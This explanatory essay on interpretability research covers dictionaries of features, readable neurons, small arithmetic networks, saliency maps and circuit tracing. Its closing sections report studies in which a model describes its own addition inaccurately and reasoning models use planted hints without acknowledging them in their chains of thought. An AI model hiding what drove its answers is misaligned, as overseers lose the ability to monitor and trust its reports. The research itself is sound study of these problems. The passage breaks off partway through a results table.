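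A dictionary also leaves things out. When researchers replace the original activations with the rebuilt ones, the model gets worse at predicting text, and *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) argued that the damage was greater than most people realised. Replacing the activations at a single layer usually made the model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Published scores hid this because they gave equal rises in loss equal weight. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, since reducing loss takes more computing power the lower it gets. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that this seemed true, though converting loss into computing power is difficult. He guessed that the tool could still be useful.

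Sparse autoencoders trained on language models with random weights produce features with interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models. One possible reason is that text has its own structure. Even a random network gives different activations for different words, so an autoencoder can find a direction for a particular word and an AI can label it correctly, though the network never learned anything about the word. Some features of trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but a good average score isn't evidence that the network learned anything.

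In March 2025 Nanda's team announced it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. The team had tried using them to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations did better than classifiers built from autoencoder features, including on kinds of request that were not in the training data. The team thought the method might still help people explore a model when they don't know what to look for. Other researchers have since trained language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences, with tools such as natural language autoencoders.

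### Taking the weights apart

Even a perfect dictionary of features would list only what the model represents. It wouldn't show how the model's weights compute one feature from another. Parameter decomposition, developed at Apollo Research and then at Goodfire, splits up the weights themselves. Bushnaq, the critic of sparse autoencoders, helped invent it.

The lamp networks contain simple examples of these pieces. Four weights connect the two switches to neurons A and B. In the first network all four are 1, so they form a single piece that adds the switches and passes the sum to both neurons, which differ only in their biases. In the second network the weights are 1 and −1 for neuron A and −1 and 1 for neuron B. These also form a single piece, but it takes the difference between the switches and passes it to the two neurons with opposite signs. Looking at the pieces therefore shows directly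 that the first network adds the switches and the second compares them.

In a large network nobody knows the pieces in advance, so training has to find them. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey described one way to do this in 2025, called stochastic parameter decomposition. It represents each table of weights as a sum of simple pieces, each of which responds to one pattern of activations and produces another. A helper network estimates how important each piece is for a given input, from 0 to 1. To check these estimates, the method turns down the pieces rated unimportant by random amounts and compares the model's output with the original. Training aims to make the pieces add up to the original weights, keep the output close to the original under these random changes, and make as few pieces as possible important for any one input.

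This test is stricter than asking whether a label sounds right, because turning down a piece that the method wrongly calls unimportant will change the output. On the toy network with five features and two stored numbers, the method produced one piece for each feature. But people already knew the right answer for that network, which they don't for a language model.

Goodfire has since applied a newer version, called VPD, to a language model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, points out that in the layers of neurons, VPD found fewer pieces in use than neurons. We would expect more pieces than neurons if the neurons were sharing many more jobs than there are neurons. The lower count suggests they aren't, but it depends on the method, which might have merged separate pieces or missed rare ones.

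Linsefors thinks superposition is common, but in the residual stream rather than among the neurons. The residual stream is a running list of numbers that each layer of a language model reads from and adds its results to. Everything that one layer passes to a later one has to fit in this list, so the need for compression is greatest there. In Linsefors's opinion, superposition among the neurons as well would cause too much interference, and correcting the resulting errors would probably take more resources than the superposition saved. The pentagon fits this view, because its two crowded numbers only store values and have no threshold, while the five units that read from them have thresholds and stand for one feature each.

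### Cammarata and Nanda on readable neurons

By late 2026, some researchers already doubted that neurons were as tangled as they had seemed. On 15 October, Cammarata made the strongest public case for this view in a 26,000-word essay. It argued that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition, including some that Cammarata had helped collect, and that they could study networks directly without untangling them first.

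Much of the argument concerns InceptionV1. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata now thinks that the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape found in both. In another well-known example, a car detector seemed to spread its signal across a group of dog neurons in the next layer, from which later layers could recover it. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the later layers uses that combination, and knows of no other published example of this kind.

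Superposition predicts that a network short of capacity should start to combine unrelated things. Cammarata also tested this by training improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had coarser neurons instead, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for particular kinds. This is good evidence about that family of image networks but weaker evidence about language models, which have to store a great many arbitrary facts.

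For language models, Cammarata relied on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. Neurons in such models can output positive or negative numbers, which often mean different things, so the audit counted each direction, or "pole", separately.

| Cammarata's finding | Share of neuron poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
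| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

These figures depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata says. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting weak responses gives a neuron more jobs, though usually related ones. Some responses seemed unrelated only because of the tools used to study them. The Titanic neuron sometimes activated when the next word was going to be "boat", but the software analyzed only the preceding words, so it didn't detect the connection.

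Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually comes to respond to more related things during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, but its history shows how its responses are related. Some chain of small steps connects almost any two things, though, so this is a loose sense of "related". The explanation would be more convincing if researchers could predict which steps a neuron will take.

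The essay caused a stir. Nanda, who disagreed with its conclusion, said the work was interesting but did not significantly change the big picture of interpretability, according to *Media Monitor*. The International Business Times UK reported that, in Nanda's view, the claim stretches "readable" too far. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Cammarata accepted that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

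### What Goodfire means by readable

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) call a neuron interpretable if its strong activations serve a small number of purposes in the network and a short description is enough to predict them. They say that some neurons are polysemantic, which means they have more than one meaning.

Tigges and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model in which each layer contains many groups of neurons, called experts, and only a few run for any one token. They first switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced what drove each neuron and which later parts of the model used its output, and sorted its activity into "modes" according to these connections. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

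AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote a description of each. The team tested these descriptions in three ways. Another AI used them to judge whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values that an AI had guessed from the description. The guesses repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. Finally, an AI used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

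The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks, because random text is an easy comparison. A neuron for Colorado will rarely fire on a random passage, so a description as loose as "places in the western United States" might do nearly as well as "Colorado". The 73% figure is better evidence, since the description has to give the right activation strength at each token, but that figure covers only strong activations. By Bushnaq's argument about loss, a rise of 2.9% could matter more than it appears to.

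Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide independent support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, they looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of the Gospel of John. It looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. An automatic description based on when the neuron fires didn't mention John. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

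Fairly good evidence now supports the claim that many neurons are readable, at least for strong activations in the open models these teams studied. This doesn't show that Nanda was wrong, because the Goodfire tests measure how well descriptions predict neurons' activity, while Nanda's team judged sparse autoencoders by whether they helped with a practical task. To meet that standard, neuron descriptions would need to help people predict or correct what a model does.

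### What the list would leave out

Someone could have an accurate label for every neuron in a model and still not know what the model does. The first lamp network has only two neurons. If its output weight of −2 were changed to −1, both neurons would keep the same labels, but the lamp would be on whenever at least one switch is up. The two versions differ in how they combine the neurons, and researchers have traced such combinations from beginning to end only in very small networks.

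A language model has far more to combine. It also has attention heads, which move information from one token to another and which a list of neurons leaves out. Many neurons matter even for a single token. The 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept amounts to 320 neurons in every layer, so a reply of 1,000 tokens involves 320,000 strong activations per layer. Even if each had a sensible label, a person couldn't follow them all.

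Larger models seem to make this worse. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest model has so many more neurons that it needs about twenty times as many. The share is a reasonable measure of how sparse a network is, but the number is closer to how much work it takes to explain one of the network's answers.

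The same difficulty arises with facts, on a smaller scale. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which generally represented concepts related to the fact. That is easier to interpret than the worst case of superposition, in which the neurons would have had no recognisable connection to the fact. Even so, a single neuron's label is not enough to work out what information the model has stored.

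Labels also depend on the text that researchers happened to use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that this research was originally meant to explain and predict harmful behaviour, including in situations unlike the training data. A label that fits nearly all ordinary text may be wrong in those situations. Tigges and colleagues found a neuron for Colorado that also, in rare cases, responds to tornadoes, and someone who had tested it on less text could easily have labelled it only "Colorado".

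## What taking apart very small networks has shown

If size were the only obstacle, researchers should be able to fully explain a small enough network. They have come close in one well-known case. For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 20 is 120, so the right answer is 7. Mathematicians call this modular addition, and clocks do it with 12 in place of 113, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock.

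The network was a small transformer, the kind used in today's language models. It had one layer, 512 neurons and roughly 227,000 weights. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It eventually got nearly all the others right, so it had learned some general method and hadn't just memorised answers.

### Adding with waves

The network uses trigonometry. It represents each number a as a point on a circle by computing the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. Adding 1 to a turns the point through the angle w. After 113 such steps, the point has gone round exactly k times and is back where it started, so the network doesn't need to compute a remainder.

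Adding two numbers now means adding two angles, and the network can do this by multiplying and adding the coordinates it already has:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then has to turn the combined angle back into a number. It does this by giving a score to every candidate answer c from 0 to 112:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

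The score is exactly 1 when c is the right answer and lower for every other candidate, but sometimes only slightly lower. The network gets round this by using five values of k and adding up the scores. For 100 + 20, here is how the right answer, 7, compares with a wrong one, 15:

| k | Score for 7 | Score for 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1.000 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1.000 | 0.819 |
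| 42 | 1.000 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1.000 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5.000 | 1.395 |

The two answers are almost tied with k = 14 alone, but 15 is far behind with all five waves. If the five waves count equally, no wrong answer for any sum gets a total above 2.6.

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by altering the network. Removing any one of the five waves from the output made the loss much worse, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70%, which suggests that the rest of the output was mostly noise. They also replaced the activations of 433 neurons with values from a trigonometric formula, which raised the loss by only 3% and did not affect accuracy. In the most convincing test, they removed ten directions from the neurons' activations, two for each wave, and the network did worse than random guessing.

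The explanation also revealed learning that could not be seen in the network's answers. The network memorised its training sums in the first 1,400 passes through the data, then did badly on new sums for thousands more passes before suddenly improving. By tracking the five waves, Nanda and colleagues found that the network had been building the general method throughout those thousands of passes, and that the sudden improvement came when it shed the memorised answers.

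This is among the best explanations of a trained network, but the formula fit the other 79 neurons less well, and the analysis took a lot of manual work for a network that does only one thing. The network also adds in a strange way, where a programmer would write the whole task in one line, as (a + b) % 113.

### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add numbers modulo 59 and found that some use a second method. They call Nanda's method the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

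Both methods start with numbers on a circle, but the Pizza takes the midpoint between two numbers instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the midpoint between 6 and 10 lies in the direction of 8, opposite 2. Both pairs add up to 4 on a clock, and every pair that adds up to 4 has its midpoint on the line between 2 and 8. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by checking which line is closest to the midpoint. The regions closest to each line look like slices of pizza.

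This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 5 and 11 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 6 and 12, although the first pair adds up to 4 and the second to 6. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close and give a weak signal. The network makes up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues restricted it to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and its errors were concentrated where the Pizza method would be expected to fail.

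Which method a network learns depends on details of its design. The Clock has to multiply quantities that depend on the two inputs, which attention heads make easy. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which a pair of ordinary neurons can compute. Zhong and colleagues varied how much the attention heads could do. Networks with little attention mostly learned the Pizza and networks with more learned the Clock, though wider networks needed more attention to learn the Clock. Both kinds reached perfect accuracy, so, as with the two lamp networks, their answers alone would not distinguish them.

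Many of the networks used neither method. Only about 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others used lines or complicated three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future study. Their test for a circle was strict, so some of the networks that failed it may have been doing something similar. Interpretability researchers have worked out how only some networks do modular addition, though people sometimes talk as if they had solved the whole problem.

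A more abstract description might cover more of them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a single algorithm behind the different versions. If there is one, the Clock and the Pizza would be two ways of carrying it out, and a researcher who knew it would have less to learn about each new network.

### Multiplication in the wrong mathematics

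Networks that multiply modulo a prime number seemed much messier than networks that add. When researchers broke them down into waves, as Nanda and colleagues had done for addition, they found every possible frequency instead of a handful. Multiplication seemed to need a different, less readable method.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the mess came from the analysis. The usual waves suit addition, and multiplication has its own version. Take multiplication modulo 7. Every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, once multiples of 7 are removed:

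| Power of 3 | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

If we keep only the remainder after dividing by 7, 2 is the 2nd power of 3 and 6 is the 3rd power. To multiply 2 by 6, we add the exponents 2 and 3, and the 5th power of 3 gives 5. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, because 12 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 5. Multiplication has become addition, as it does with ordinary logarithms. When the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent before looking for waves, they found that the network used only a few frequencies and that its neurons fell into clear groups.

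This is good evidence that a network can look incomprehensible to someone who lacks the right concept, as the microprocessor did to anyone who had never heard of an adder. It helped that mathematicians have known about these logarithms for centuries, whereas nobody has a similar theory of what a language model does when it writes a letter.

### Ten weights, and then 432

All these networks do tidy mathematics and have thousands of weights. Networks with only a few hundred weights can still be hard to understand. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights that perform simple tasks. When ARC released it, the largest network its researchers thought they more or less fully understood had 32 weights.

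The networks ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read the numbers one at a time and update all their neurons after each. The smallest handles two numbers with ten weights and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. ARC wrote a perfect version by hand. After it has read both numbers, its two neurons hold:

- Neuron A: second number − first number, with negatives set to zero
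- Neuron B: first number − second number, with negatives set to zero

The first number is smaller if A is active, and the second is smaller if B is active. The trained network does nearly the same thing, but its weights don't balance exactly, which causes its rare mistakes.

The network that defeated ARC has 16 neurons and 432 weights, and reads ten numbers. It is right 95.3% of the time. ARC could explain some of it. Neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of the two neurons' previous values, and neuron 4 takes the new number minus that sum, with negatives set to zero. For a list that begins 3, 7, 5:

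| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum (largest so far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Three more neurons build on this pair. Neuron 7 measures how far the newest number is below the largest so far. Neurons 6 and 1 do the same, but each ignores one particular earlier number. This helps find the second-largest number, which is the largest of those left when the largest is removed. ARC used this idea to design by hand a network that is right 99% of the time, more often than the trained one.

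But that explains only five of the 16 neurons. Most of the other 11 have many connections, and ARC could not match them to parts of its hand-built design. The descriptions of the five are also approximations, and the errors build up as neurons depend on one another.

ARC also holds explanations to an unusually strict standard. Running the network on 10,000 random lists typically measures its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC wants to calculate the accuracy from the weights, without relying on examples, at least as precisely as sampling would with the same amount of computing. It calls such a calculation a mechanistic estimate. The idea is that someone who really understood why the network works would also know how often it fails. ARC met this standard for the ten-weight network and roughly matched sampling for the one with 32 weights, but fell short for the one with 432.

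ARC sets a stricter standard for full understanding. An explanation usually relies on facts about the weights that would be surprising in a random network. ARC measures this surprise in bits, where one bit is as surprising as correctly calling a coin toss. Its explanation of the ten-weight network used about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparisons between them, and 22 for two pairs of quantities that happen to be almost equal. Training plausibly had to introduce about that much surprise, which would leave little unexplained. ARC found the explanation partly by checking every case, and the number of cases grows exponentially with the network's depth.

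These standards are probably too strict for everyday purposes, since a mechanic can understand an engine without being able to calculate how often it will break down. Nanda and colleagues didn't try to meet these standards, so the two results don't show that a network with 432 weights is harder to understand than one with 227,000. But an account that leaves out most of the neurons is incomplete even by a much looser standard, and this can happen with a network whose weights would fit on a single printed page.

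### Training with fewer connections

Researchers can also try to train networks that are easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that a neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, and that one with only a few dozen connections should be easier to follow.

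The models learned to write Python code. Gao and colleagues gave them 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could still perform it, removing as many units as they could by fixing each one at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting code.

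One task was to close quoted text with the matching quotation mark, single or double. The circuit has nine connections, and a person can check every step it takes. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text.

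A more complicated circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and uses a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake when they tested it, and long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the explanation than a tidy diagram, because the explanation predicted a mistake that nobody had been looking for.

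Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes it easier to read but less capable. Larger models can be both more capable and easier to read, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce a model that competes with the best. They have started training sparse models to imitate the computations of ordinary ones, which might avoid some of the extra computing, but their results are preliminary.

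Even a sparse model remains mostly unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a text where this changed the model's predictions, and had an AI write a short rule describing those places. They then tested the rule on new text. About 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao's model passed, and about 10% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. These rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

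The methods researchers use to find circuits can also produce unfaithful ones, which don't reflect what the full model does. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reports this problem in a replication on simple stories, though it mostly confirms that sparse models have smaller circuits. In one task the model completes sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". The full model mostly gets this right even when both names are male or both female, so it must be using the first name. But many of the extracted circuits gave whichever pronoun didn't match the second name's gender. That works on the sentences used to find the circuit, where the two people always differ in gender, but fails when both have the same gender.

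The replication even found a circuit of about 30 units for a nonsense task, in which the model had to output "when" after a girl's name and "is" after a boy's. So a small circuit that gets the right answers may be partly a product of the search. This weakens the case for the bracket circuit only slightly, because its predictions held in the full model, but the sixteen-fold figure needs checking with a better search.

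### Is it the task or the network?

Researchers disagree about why networks are hard to read. 1a3orn, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argues that the difficulty comes mostly from what networks learn about. People write about almost everything that exists and much that doesn't, so a system that predicts their writing well has to represent all of it. Any other system that predicted it equally well would be about as hard to read, however it was built. On this view, looking for a more readable kind of AI is mostly a distraction, and tables of weights are easier to study than most alternatives, including brains.

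Others reply that learned systems contain vast numbers of parameters whose purpose nobody has written down. If programmers could build a chatbot by hand, it might use a chess program for chess, an algebra program for algebra and a long list of facts. It would be enormous, but someone could look up a fact and correct it.

Defenders of the first view reply that a hand-built system with the abilities of a language model might need millions of lines of code and a million variables that nobody could name sensibly. Reducing a trillion unlabelled numbers to a billion would still leave far too many to understand. They also think modular addition is a misleading example, because it is one of the rare tasks that a program can do without any unlabelled numbers.

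The small networks are a problem for the strongest version of 1a3orn's claim. Finding the second-largest of ten numbers is simple enough that a beginner can write a program for it, but the 432-weight network is still hard to explain, so the difficulty must come from how the network does the task. ARC's hand-built version is more accurate and much easier to understand, even though it has 22 neurons instead of 16, so a lack of labels seems to matter more here than the number of parts. Gao's results also support this, since sparse and ordinary models with the same ability had circuits of very different sizes.

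But the complexity of the task matters too. The components of Gao's circuit for quotation marks have 41 connections to the rest of the model, while those of the circuit for counting brackets have about 1,500. Even counting brackets is trivial compared with most of what programmers do. Counting unlabelled numbers can also exaggerate the difficulty, because one good idea can let researchers label thousands of them at once, as the multiplication networks show.

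Based on this evidence, I think messiness explains most of the difficulty in the smallest networks, and complexity probably explains a growing share as the tasks get harder. Nobody can measure the shares in a large language model, because there is no hand-built system of equal ability to compare it with. Gao and colleagues mention the more pessimistic possibility that more capable models do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture. Experiments on addition can't rule this out, because addition has a simple description.

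## Why explanations of single decisions often mislead

People who ask for an explanation usually want to know about one decision, not the whole network. Someone refused a loan might ask what counted against them, what they would have had to change, or how the bank's program reached its decision. A true answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered, even though they sound alike.

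A made-up lending program, small enough to check by hand, shows why. It takes an applicant's income and debt in thousands of dollars, and lends to anyone who scores at least 30:

score = income − 2 × (debt − 10, with negatives set to zero)

An applicant with an income of $40,000 and debts of $16,000 scores 40 − 2 × 6 = 28, and the bank refuses. The bank can truthfully say that the debt lowered the score, and that $1,000 less debt or $2,000 more income would have been enough. But the applicant still doesn't know that the program ignores the first $10,000 of debt and counts the rest double. Without knowing that rule, nobody can work out what the program will do with the next application.

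### Which inputs mattered

Nobody can write a readable formula like this for a large network, so researchers often settle for attribution, which means scoring how much each input affected the output. Many attribution methods use slopes, as training does, but these slopes measure how the output changes when an input changes slightly. For the refused applicant, the slope is +1 for income and −2 for debt.

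A slope describes only very small changes. For someone with $8,000 of debt, the slope for debt is zero, although another $5,000 of debt would lower the score by 6. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe several methods that use more than the bare slope. One multiplies each slope by the input itself. Another, called integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input and moves in a straight line to the real one. It then multiplies the average slope along the way by the distance travelled. The refused applicant gets these results:

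| Method | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | +1 | −2 |
| Slope × input | +40 | −32 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from zero income and debt | +40 | −12 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from an income of 35 and a debt of 12 | +5 | −8 |

The rows differ on whether income or debt mattered more, yet none contains a mistake. Integrated gradients divides the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's score, so the result depends on which baseline someone picks. None of the rows shows the $10,000 threshold.

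### Scrambling the weights

For a photograph, the inputs are pixels, and researchers usually display their scores as a second picture called a saliency map. If a network labels a photo "bird" and the map highlights the bird, the explanation looks convincing. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps depended on what the network had learned.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes a test on Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects. The test replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working down. This destroys what the network has learned, so any explanation of that learning should change too. Maps of plain slopes, which show how strongly each pixel affects the output, did change, and so did the coarser maps from GradCAM. But the maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative slopes as it works back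 through the network, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. So did those from Guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM.

With slope × input and integrated gradients, the positive and negative scores were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were, but a person could still make out the bird after several more stages of scrambling. Its outline survives because both methods multiply the slopes by the picture itself. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily miss that they no longer described a working network.

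Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks could only memorise the labels and did no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as though its shape had determined the answer. The maps that failed these tests looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network.

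*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that the outcome depends on the task. Its experiments used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both plain slopes and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and gave visibly different maps for a random network. So guided backpropagation is sometimes sensitive to the weights. But when a picture contains only a bird, a map that highlights the bird is weak evidence about the network, since there is little else to highlight.

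### Using a model that needs no explanation

Even a map that passes the test may explain very little, because it can show which part of a picture the network used without showing how the network used it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin shows a photo of a dog with two maps. One marks the evidence that the photo shows a Siberian husky and the other marks the evidence that it shows a flute, and the two maps look essentially the same.

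Rudin argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Many explanations come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. If it matches the original 90% of the time, its explanations are wrong for the other 10%. Even when the two models' predictions match, they can depend on different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the scores from COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The formula depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on things that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history.

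COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If the people who type them in get 1% wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. An algorithm called CORELS searched records from Broward County, Florida, for a short list of rules that would do the same job. It predicts an arrest within two years for these people and nobody else:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
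- anyone with more than three prior offences

Rudin reports that this list is about as accurate as COMPAS. The list would still reflect any bias in whom the police arrest, but defendants could see exactly what counted against them.

Rudin disputes the common assumption that readable models must be less accurate, partly from experience predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms Rudin's team tried differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the team find and correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions more than switching algorithms did.

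This argument is strongest for structured data such as ages, debts and numbers of arrests, where each input already has a clear meaning. It is much weaker for language, because nobody has built a readable model that matches large networks at writing or answering questions. Gao and colleagues' sparse models are easier to read, but need far more computing power to reach the same ability. Rudin's proposed rule would forbid an opaque model only where an equally accurate readable one exists, so it would probably stop a bank from using one to score incomes and debts, but it wouldn't stop a company from using one for a chatbot.

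### Asking the model

Researchers can ask a chatbot to explain itself, but they need independent evidence of what happened inside it to check whether its explanation is true. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic obtained such evidence for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by the company.

They used a method called circuit tracing. They first trained a replacement for the model's neurons, made of 30 million features, most of them inactive at any one time. For a given prompt, they corrected the replacement's errors and kept the original model's attention patterns. They could then trace which features had strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the answer, and show this in a diagram called an attribution graph.

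The diagram describes the replacement model, so the team tested it by changing the original model. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the diagram ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The team suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, and the original model answered "Sacramento".

For 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel calculations. One estimated the sum, with features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other used only the last digits, combining 6 and 9 to give a number ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

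Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, and the explanation is partly right, since the model did combine 6 and 9. But the graph showed no carrying, and the reply left out the approximate calculation. The team checked that the same features had been active in this longer conversation. They think the mismatch arises because a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through a separate process that doesn't produce a description of the method.

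The team also found the feature for 6 and 9 active in text that contained no written sum. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted 1995, apparently by adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the team replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does what its label suggests, which nobody could have learned from the model's account of how it adds.

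But circuit tracing often fails. Lindsey and colleagues said it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Some of the computation ends up in the corrections, which nobody can interpret, and the method doesn't explain why the attention heads moved the information they did.

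Larger models don't seem much better at predicting their own behavior. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared several small and medium-sized models with three of the most advanced. The advanced models appeared better at predicting how AI assistants in general behave, but not at identifying their own tendencies. Their predictions about themselves were plausible general descriptions, like the story about carrying the 1, and fitted smaller models about as well as the models that made them.

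### Hints that models use without mentioning them

The explanation of 36 + 59 came after the answer and so could not have affected it. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their working, often at length, before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is part of the input for everything the model writes next, so there is more reason to expect it to reflect how the model reached its answer than there is for an explanation written afterward.

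Researchers usually test this by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought gives the hint as a reason. Chen and colleagues did this in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in their tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that had changed its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. But *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than other models did.

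Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using hints that pointed to wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with a model's size. It also depended on the hint:

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged |
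|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 35.5% |
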